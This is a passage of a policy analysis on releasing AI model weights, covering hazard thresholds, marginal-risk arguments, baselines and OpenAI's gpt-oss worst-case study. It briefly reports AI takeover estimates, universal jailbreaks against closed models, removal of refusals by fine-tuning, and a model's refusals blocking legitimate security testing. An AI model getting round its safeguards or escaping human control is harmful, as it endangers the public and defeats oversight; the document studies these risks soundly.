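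A company that fixed a number beforehand would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose it set H at a doubling of a novice's chance of success. The models of mid-2025 would pass on the best estimate from Hong and colleagues, which is 1.42. But the top of their interval is 2.62, so the same models would fail if the company had to show that a doubling was unlikely. A larger trial would narrow the interval. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation gives about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is roughly four times the size of their trial, which took eight weeks.

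The relative test has this problem too. A company that uses it must measure both its own model and the alternatives, then detect a difference that may be small. Reflection's trial ran into this difficulty. Vagueness also matters less for a model far from the threshold on either side. For a model near the threshold, a company can treat "not ruled out" as "crossed", as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Some harmless models then stay closed, but the company can correct that error later.

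### Costs and benefits above the threshold

Even a perfectly measured threshold doesn't settle whether a release would do more harm than good. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered this question in 2025, soon after the release of Opus 4, and estimated that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is relative to a world where no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards.

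Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and thinks that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives:

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 points. "Somewhat more than 0.1" could mean 0.33, or the rest could come from deadlier pandemics and from attacks that inspire imitators, both of which Greenblatt considers possible. Greenblatt says the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to commit bioterrorism.

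Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offer a partial check on Greenblatt's estimate. Forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That increase would match Greenblatt's 0.1 percentage points only if the yearly chance of a Covid-sized, human-caused pandemic were already about 0.1%. The 2025 trial found nothing close to a fivefold uplift.

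Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. On those grounds alone, release would do more harm than good. But Greenblatt worries most that far more capable AI systems could later escape human control, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

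Greenblatt expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged over all outcomes, so on that estimate a very small reduction in the danger would be enough. The table shows what share of those deaths open release would have to prevent to offset one year of the estimated harm, assuming a world population of 8 billion. It also shows how that share changes for people who are less worried.

| Expected share of people killed by later AI | Expected deaths | Reduction that offsets 100,000 deaths |
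|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 800 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 in 8 |

Someone who estimates the later danger at 0.01% would need to think that open weights prevent an eighth of that danger for each year of harm, which is hard to believe. The case for release above the threshold therefore depends on being very worried about AI takeover and on open weights making it less likely. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also make takeover more likely, for instance by helping outsiders build more capable systems.

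Greenblatt would not campaign for release either, because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit. Greenblatt also would not campaign against it, partly because a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. But Greenblatt would press companies to keep their safety commitments, and describes publishing such a model as a unilateral and aggressive act unless a legitimate and impartial body had made the decision. Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive independently, and probably once they can speed up the development of new biological weapons, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

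A defender of thresholds can accept much of this and still argue for keeping the model closed, because researchers can get much of the benefit without public release of the weights. Tse and colleagues list access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads for approved users among the alternatives. Greenblatt agrees that open weights would be worth substantially less if companies gave safety researchers better access. This argument is especially strong for a superseded model, since its developer gives up little commercially by letting researchers study it closely. It is weaker for public awareness, which vetted access would barely improve.

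Greenblatt's figure also covers the change from no open models at this level to some. It is not an estimate of how many deaths a second or a tenth such release would add.

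## The argument that the capability is already available

A company can accept that the first open model with a dangerous ability may do serious harm, and still deny that the second one adds to it. For a model m, the full argument runs:

1. Anyone can already download another model, e, that is at least as capable as m.
2. Anyone who would misuse m could use e instead.
3. Publishing m would therefore add almost no harm.
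4. A company may publish a model if doing so adds almost no harm and has real benefits.

If all four are true, the company may publish m. The first two are factual claims, and the third depends on them. The fourth is a moral claim, and people who think a company is responsible for whatever its own model does can reject it even if the other three are true.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument takes its idea of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. They applied the idea to deliberate misuse. For example, an open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. They also proposed six steps for analysing any kind of misuse and worked through two examples.

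| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
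| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models can depict a chosen person, and real victims exist |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Stopping the models' spread is generally not feasible, but removing versions built for this purpose is |
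| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second.

They also checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. For example, a biosecurity study by Gopal and colleagues clearly identified its threat as untrained people obtaining pandemic pathogens, but it did not examine how such a person might proceed without AI or compare the model's help with what the internet offers. A study of disinformation showed that AI made content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. In a summary for Stanford HAI, an AI institute, the same researchers called an MIT biosecurity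 study a "cautionary tale" for similar reasons.

Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open models add risk. Such a study doesn't show that they add no risk, either. A company that relies on premise 3 claims that the added harm is small, and it needs the same six steps to support that claim. Kapoor and colleagues did not endorse premise 4 either. They wrote that their framework cannot settle release decisions because it does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed.

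Their low estimate for software flaws was also provisional because it assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open model, significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

Later writers have mostly accepted the principle but criticized how companies apply it. Tse and colleagues agree that an open model adds minimal risk if it replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But they find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm later modifications will do. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

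OpenAI used a version of the argument for gpt-oss in 2025, when it concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this ties the release decision to a "moving target", with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

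### Equal averages can hide unequal dangers

Premise 1 can be true of a model's average ability without being true of the ability that matters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 almost tied with Moonshot's open Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Going by that index, someone could have said that an equal model was already open. But Z.AI considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 had therefore not made GLM-5.3's hacking ability available.

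The same can be true of a retired flagship, so the company has to check each dangerous field separately, sometimes with more than one test. In June 2026, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applied the argument to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Z.AI had just released GLM-5.2, and two security evaluations found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But GLM-5.2 only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's long simulated attacks, so on that evidence no downloadable model yet matched Mythos Preview.

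*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may also overestimate a competitor's model because they rely on its maker's published claims. This problem is easier to solve when the competitor's model is open, because the company can download it, remove its safeguards, retrain it for harm, and put it through the same tests as its own model.

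Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, made a serious attempt at such a comparison for its open Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case abilities. It concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed. But it called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or handling of images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use.

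### Whether misusers would use the other model

Under premise 2, misusers *could* use e, but premise 3 holds only if they actually do, and do just as much harm with it.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined a closely related practice, in which some companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Publishing the weights is the extreme version of this, because it gives up most safeguards. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same: misusers know about the competitor's model, they can switch to it easily, and the two models together are no more useful than one alone. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

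The argument assumes that people who would misuse a model already know about the open alternatives, which might not hold if OpenAI opened GPT-4o. Someone with no technical background who wants help with a fraud might have heard of ChatGPT but not of Kimi K2.5, and might never have thought to look for an open model. News coverage of the release would tell them that they could now run a famous chatbot without its maker's filters. An experienced criminal would have found Kimi K2.5 already. The people who depend on a familiar name are probably less skilled, but a capable model could also help them most.

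A famous maker also attracts developers, who build tools that make a model easier to use. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 38,000 of Mistral's, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Most of this work is presumably harmless, and the counts don't measure misuse. But Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release. A well-known old model could have more such versions than an obscure model of equal ability.

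Switching can be harder than it looks, as the spread of fake sexual images shows. People could make such images in Photoshop long before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an image model, in August 2022, but Photoshop takes skill. Users easily got round Stable Diffusion's filters, and Kapoor and colleagues found that non-experts could use versions adapted to depict a particular person much more easily than Photoshop. Many prominent image models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. The release did considerable harm by extending the ability to people without Photoshop skills.

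Language models also differ in size and cost. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly guessed in April 2026 that running a model of Mythos Preview's scale would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could therefore use such a model than download it. The estimate was meant to calm fears of an open Mythos. Tse and colleagues similarly think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

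But if this is right, it weakens premise 2 whenever the existing model is the larger one. Suppose e needs a rack of servers and m runs on a single graphics card. Publishing m would give the ability to people who could not afford to run e. Hosting companies narrow this gap by selling access to large open models at low prices. Hosted access helps least when someone wants to retrain a model privately or keep an outside company from seeing what they do with it.

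Two models can also be more dangerous together even if neither is better overall. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them. As a made-up example, suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it. Model e succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while m has the opposite strengths. The chances of completing the attack are:

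one model alone: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

both models: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Both models average 50% across the two steps, so comparing their averages would not have shown the added risk. If m were no better than e at either step, adding it would not have helped the attacker in this example. An old model is more likely to offer no advantage at any step, because misusers can already choose from many open models with different strengths. The company should therefore compare m with the best open model at each dangerous skill, rather than with a single rival overall.

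### Harms that need one capable model and harms that grow with users

Whether a second model matters also depends on the kind of harm. Let n be the number of people who would use m if the company published it. Let p be the chance that one of them causes or suffers serious harm with m, and q the same chance with whatever they would otherwise have used. The added harm is then:

n × (p − q)

The argument is strongest for harms that require only one capable model. A terrorist who needs one such model and already has e is equally likely to succeed with or without m. In that case p equals q, so publishing m adds no risk, however terrible the attack would be.

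Bad health advice is different, because nobody goes looking for it. Williams and colleagues list it with help in suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot contributes to a user's loss of touch with reality, as harms that grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose m attracts 100,000 people from a safer closed chatbot, and serious harm befalls one user in 10,000 with m but one in 50,000 with the safer product. Publishing m would then lead to eight more cases:

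100,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) = 10 − 2 = 8

The existence of e does not prevent those eight cases, because these people were not using it. If they had been using it, and it was just as risky, q would equal p and the release would again add nothing. The harm the release adds depends on how many people it draws away from something safer.

This matters for GPT-4o because many people who want it back probably use newer closed chatbots now. The lawsuits over GPT-4o allege harms of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues designed a comparison limited to deliberate misuse, which would leave these harms out.

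Ordinary cybercrime is an intermediate case. An attacker who already uses e may do no more damage with m, but each person who takes up cybercrime because of m adds more victims.

Williams and colleagues doubt the argument most when the danger is AI systems escaping human control. If each of two models independently had a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. But Tse and colleagues leave this danger out of their framework for open models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

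### What defenders of open models reply

Some defenders of open models think this argument wrongly implies that a company needs an excuse to publish. The AI Frontiers article notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and objects to making this a general rule. It argues that companies should be free to publish powerful models by default, and that governments should restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. There are many defences besides safeguards on the model. For example, banks can block fraudulent payments and security firms can fix vulnerabilities. If open models always had to stay behind the frontier, everyone else would have to rent capable AI from a few companies, which the article calls "digital feudalism".

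On this view a company could publish a model even if premise 1 were false, so opening an old one should be easy to justify. The article does accept that governments could require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision. But its claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" dates from August 2025, before any open model had GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Its demand for confident evidence is also hard to meet in time, because some of that evidence will appear only after an irreversible release.

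Concern about dependence on a few companies supports having good open models more than it supports opening another old one. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest case for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But if e is already open and just as capable, it provides most of that protection.

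Other defenders say that critics exaggerate the harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert had expected such a release to lead to more cyberattacks, but to accelerate the risk rather than cause a sudden jump. Lambert's evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights.

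"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, came afterward. Lambert still largely stands by the claim, but is nervous about it and admits that "fine" may understate the turbulence ahead. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

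The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders also find and report flaws, and we can't tell from the number of reports how much open models contributed. If Lambert is right, a second open model with the same abilities should matter even less than the first. But this reply doesn't depend on the first model having been published. It is in effect a claim that the ability is less dangerous than people feared, which is a reason to raise the absolute hazard threshold H.

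### Where the argument succeeds

The argument's factual claim holds for a retired model if existing open models match it at every dangerous skill and are as easy to find, run and modify. Publishing the retired model should then add very little to the risk of rare, deliberate misuse. Grok 2.5 may have been such a model in August 2025, but xAI's announcement included no tests of dangerous skills to confirm this.

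For GPT-4o, the argument probably succeeds for biological weapons and advanced hacking, because much stronger open models now exist. It fails for the harms alleged in the lawsuits, because publication could draw vulnerable people away from safer chatbots. It also fails for any old model that is still better than the open models in one dangerous field, and for any small model that gives a dangerous ability to people who could not afford to run the models that already had it.

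## Choosing the baseline: older tools, a safeguarded closed API or the best open model

Publishing a model can seem to add a great deal of danger or almost none, depending on what the company compares it with. A company that wants to open a retired flagship could compare it with the search engines people used before modern AI, with the best model anyone can already download, or with the newer closed models that people can pay to use.

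Williams and colleagues note that companies can also compare a model with how well people do the same task, or with their own previous model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers use all of these baselines, but inconsistently. Established risk management mostly avoids this problem by estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after safety measures, without subtracting a baseline.

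### Fixed and moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two types of baseline to choose from. A "pre-AI" baseline is fixed at what people had before modern AI systems, for example the technology of 2023. The name is loose, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the fixed date is the important part. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever a developer releases a stronger one.

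Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which type of baseline they use. They recommend that developers state their baseline, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline can be an estimate rather than a comparison group in a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. Specialists review these estimates. It then estimates how much risk language models add. This way nobody has to recruit novices and keep them away from recent AI. The method works less well for the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because there is no historical rate to start from.

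The Frontier Model Forum describes the choice between fixed and moving baselines as a trade-off. A standard that a company sets in 2023 and never adjusts is clear and consistent. But it could put the company at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and companies may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. It also doesn't account for changes in the threats people face, including changes unrelated to AI. A moving baseline adapts to those changes, but many small increases in risk can add up, and one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone.

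*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers to limit the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It says companies should state the increase as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it says it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, or systems that competitors will probably release soon. Counting future releases could make every company reckless, partly because each expects the others to be. A company makes this mistake if it opens an old model today because a rival will surely publish something as good next month, and the rival may be reasoning the same way.

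*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet search, not with every available model. It argues that models without adequate safeguards are already widespread, so a company could use them to justify progressively more dangerous releases.

A baseline used to predict what one release will change is wrong if it leaves out badly safeguarded models, because those models already exist. But a baseline can also be a standard of conduct, and then it is reasonable to leave them out so that one company's carelessness doesn't lower the standard for the rest. Much of the disagreement about baselines comes from people using the word for both purposes.

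### One model, four answers

Suppose testers could score every tool from 0 to 100 on dangerous ability in some field, such as biology (the numbers here are invented). Web search scores 20, the best open model scores 60, and a new model that a company is thinking of publishing scores 62. Both models' scores assume that someone has removed their safeguards. The best closed flagship scores 85 without its safeguards, but with them it helps a misuser only as much as an unrestricted model scoring 45 would.

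If misusers always choose the most helpful tool, a model that scores below the baseline adds nothing.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 42 |
| Best open model | 60 | 2 |
| Closed flagship without safeguards | 85 | Nothing |
| Closed flagship with safeguards, in effect | 45 | 17 |

The model is "new" only in that people can't download it yet. The calculation would be the same if it were a retired flagship.

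The absolute test uses only the model's own score and the hazard threshold H. If H is 70, the model passes, because 62 is below 70. If H is 55, it fails whichever baseline we choose. The best open model is then also above the threshold, so this is the hard case in which another developer has already published something too dangerous.

A fixed baseline gives the same verdicts as an absolute threshold if the company also fixes how much a model may add. Call that limit k. A company that compares every model with web search publishes m if:

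m − 20 < k

which is the same as:

m < 20 + k

A k of 50 gives an H of 70, and a k of 35 gives an H of 55. So a company that says it measures marginal risk may in practice be applying the absolute test. With the best open model as the baseline, the condition becomes m < 60 + k, and the 60 rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

The moving baseline also demands more precise measurement. Suppose each score could be wrong by 3 points in either direction, and that the errors are independent. The error on a difference between two scores is then:

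√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A difference of 42 is obvious despite an error of that size, but a measured difference of 2 could easily be 6 in reality, or the new model could be the weaker one.

A small difference in ability can also produce a large difference in harm. If an attack works only with a tool that scores at least 61, a 2-point improvement from just below that score makes the attack possible. A company that relies on a narrow gap therefore needs some reason to think that the gap contains no such threshold.

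### Why a closed model's raw ability is the wrong baseline

Supporters of opening an old model often point out that newer closed models are better. In the example, they compare the old model with the flagship's 85 and conclude that publication adds nothing. But 85 is what the flagship could do without safeguards, and its developer doesn't sell that version to the public.

Someone trying to misuse a closed model faces refusals, filters, monitoring, bans and sometimes identity checks. Zhang cites Anthropic's policy for verifying customers' identities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. To use those models, a criminal would first have to pass as a legitimate organisation.

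These obstacles matter most for long projects. If a project needs 20 separate requests, and each has a 90% chance of getting through, the chance that all of them do is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Real misusers can try again, and a trick that works once will often work a second time, so their chances may be much better than that. On the other hand, an API provider can end the whole project by banning them, which nobody can do to someone running a downloaded model.

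AISI assumes that the difference between safeguarded closed models and open models matters. It describes a period in which people can act before today's leading hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. That period would not exist if attackers could already get everything they wanted from the closed models.

It would be equally wrong to treat the safeguards as perfect. That assumes a misuser gets nothing from the closed flagship beyond what web search provides, so publishing the new model would seem to add 42 points if there were no open models. The company needs to use the flagship's effective ability (45 in the example), which is the help a misuser can get from it with the safeguards in place.

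Misusers will use the best tool they can get, so the baseline for predicting the effect of a release is the higher of two numbers. Let o be the worst-case ability of the best open model and e the effective ability of the best closed one. If m is above both, publishing it adds:

m − max(o, e)

With the example's numbers, this is 62 − 60, or 2. The closed flagship doesn't affect the result because the best open model is already more useful to a misuser. It would matter only if no open model scored above the flagship's 45, and the result would then be 62 − 45, or 17.

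Even 17 may be too low, because an average effective ability can conceal large differences between people. Suppose some misusers get past all the flagship's safeguards and have the full 85, while everyone else gets no further than web search and has 20. An average of 45 then means that about 38% get past:

0.38 × 85 + 0.62 × 20 ≈ 45

If there is no open model, publishing m gives an extra 42 points to the 62% whom the safeguards were stopping and nothing to the other 38%. The average increase is then about 26 points, rather than 17.

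A closed API also makes a poor baseline because its developer can change it. Suppose a company publishes m because it adds only 17 points to what the closed flagship offers, and the flagship's developer then improves its safeguards, cutting the flagship's effective ability to 30. The published model now adds 32 points, and the company can't take it back. This could not have happened if the company had compared m with an equally capable open model, because nobody can withdraw that model either.

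Using a company's own safeguarded flagship as the baseline also creates a bad incentive. The weaker the safeguards, the more harmful help people can get from the flagship, and the less an old model appears to add. A careless company would therefore find it easier to justify opening its old models than a careful one.

A retired model's own record also has to be corrected for the safeguards it ran under. People used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for years while OpenAI could filter requests and ban accounts, so even a record with no weapons misuse would be weak evidence of what people could do with the weights.

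### How well the safeguards hold

Recent tests suggest that closed models' safeguards work much better at some companies than at others. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards on the open model GLM-5.3, but the same attacks all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This suggests that Claude's safeguards stop casual misusers. It doesn't show that they are unbreakable, because more patient attackers would try more difficult attacks and Anthropic was testing its own product.

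Other closed models did worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These are prompts that work against a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. For someone with such a prompt, these models' effective ability may have been close to their raw ability. The companies can fix the weaknesses once they know about them, but this doesn't undo any earlier misuse.

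In 2026, SaferAI, another nonprofit, evaluated Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 and found that it trailed two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Although Opus 4.7 is the more capable model, anyone who simply typed in those hacking tasks would have got more help from GLM-5.2.

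The refusal results depend on how testers word the tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because people who run it themselves can remove the refusals.

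CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with filters and other system-level safeguards switched off, and tested safeguards on the versions the public gets. Separating the two questions is sensible, but it means the capability lag compares an open model with closed versions that ordinary customers can't use. The open model may therefore be further behind in ability than in usefulness to a misuser.

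CAISI's scores give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its system-level safeguards off and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Suppose a blocked attempt with GPT-5.5 yields nothing. An attacker who could use only one of the models would do better with GPT-5.5 if more than about half of the attempts got past its safeguards:

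21.4 / 40.7 ≈ 53%

For an attacker who succeeded less often than that, GLM-5.2 would be the better tool, despite scoring only about half as much.

A model that never refuses still can't help with tasks beyond its ability. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 performed in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 overall, though less reliably. It solved none of the challenges that required a long chain of steps. It often got through the early stages of an attack but then failed to build on them. For an attack that long, a misuser might do better with a stronger closed model, even if its safeguards held most of the time.

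Safeguards stop legitimate users too, as SaferAI's unfinished benchmark shows. So a company should use effective ability to judge the benefits of a release as well as its risks. A defender whom the closed models refuse gains more from an open one than a comparison of raw scores suggests. According to The Next Web, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

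### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI used several of these baselines together before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release, they gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added to existing technology.

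It isn't obvious that the relative test should get more weight when a model is open. OpenAI can offset a closed model's dangerous ability through monitoring and bans, but it can't do this with an open model, so the harm depends more on what misusers already have. But the inability to intervene is an equally good reason to give more weight to the absolute test, since a company that can't correct a mistake should be more careful about publishing dangerous abilities at all.

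Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the other danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from OpenAI's High threshold in that area.

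They compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also used a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper bound on what an adversary could get by working around o3's safeguards.

| Baseline | What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: tools of 2021 | OpenAI's High threshold | Below High |
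| Best open model | R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Level or slightly ahead on most tests |
| Closed flagship without safeguards | o3 without refusals | Below on most tests |
| Closed flagship with safeguards | No comparison | Unknown |

On outside tests run with SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three. The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's model card for the released version, o3 also scored higher on tacit knowledge.

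The retrained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1 at spotting errors in laboratory procedures. Its clearest lead over the open models was on a new test based on 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that can't be found online. On this test, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three open rivals even before the retraining, which is the study's best evidence that the release added to what open models could already do. All the models still scored below 36.4%, OpenAI's marker of strong expert performance.

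In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training barely improved its scores. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the company's High capability threshold in biology or hacking.

The comparison with o3 served two purposes. It is good evidence for the absolute test, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that mostly scored below o3 was probably below High as well. It is weak evidence about what gpt-oss added to the closed models people could use, because the baseline is o3 without refusals, like the 85 in the invented example. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how much biological help a misuser could get from o3 with its safeguards on.

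The researchers tested the ordinary o3 on hacking tasks because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Its effective ability was almost the same as its raw ability, which is very different from what SaferAI found with Claude Opus 4.7 a year later. The tasks and companies were different, so the contrast doesn't prove a trend. But a company can't assume that an estimate of effective ability from one field or year applies to another.

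The baseline for gpt-oss changed during OpenAI's study. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. According to the model card, these newer models were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, it would have had only the first comparison, in which gpt-oss was ahead.

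### How far to trust the study

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to measure its worst-case capacity for harm, but did not retrain the rival open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. In the invented example, it would be like scoring the best open model at 60 when retraining could raise it to 66, so that a release that adds nothing appears to add 2 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that most differences in set-up favoured their own model.

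So the main bias in the relative comparison made OpenAI's conclusion harder to reach, but the absolute comparison is biased in the other direction. The researchers say they may have missed some of gpt-oss's capabilities because they had fairly little specialist training data and used simple software tools. They also note that an adversary could try teaching the model the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Any of this could put the true worst case closer to High. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

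Outside reviewers checked the absolute comparison more closely than the relative one. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test whether someone could raise gpt-oss to High, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. In total, OpenAI received 22 recommendations from reviewers and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, but OpenAI itself made the comparisons with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, on which its final claim about open models depends.

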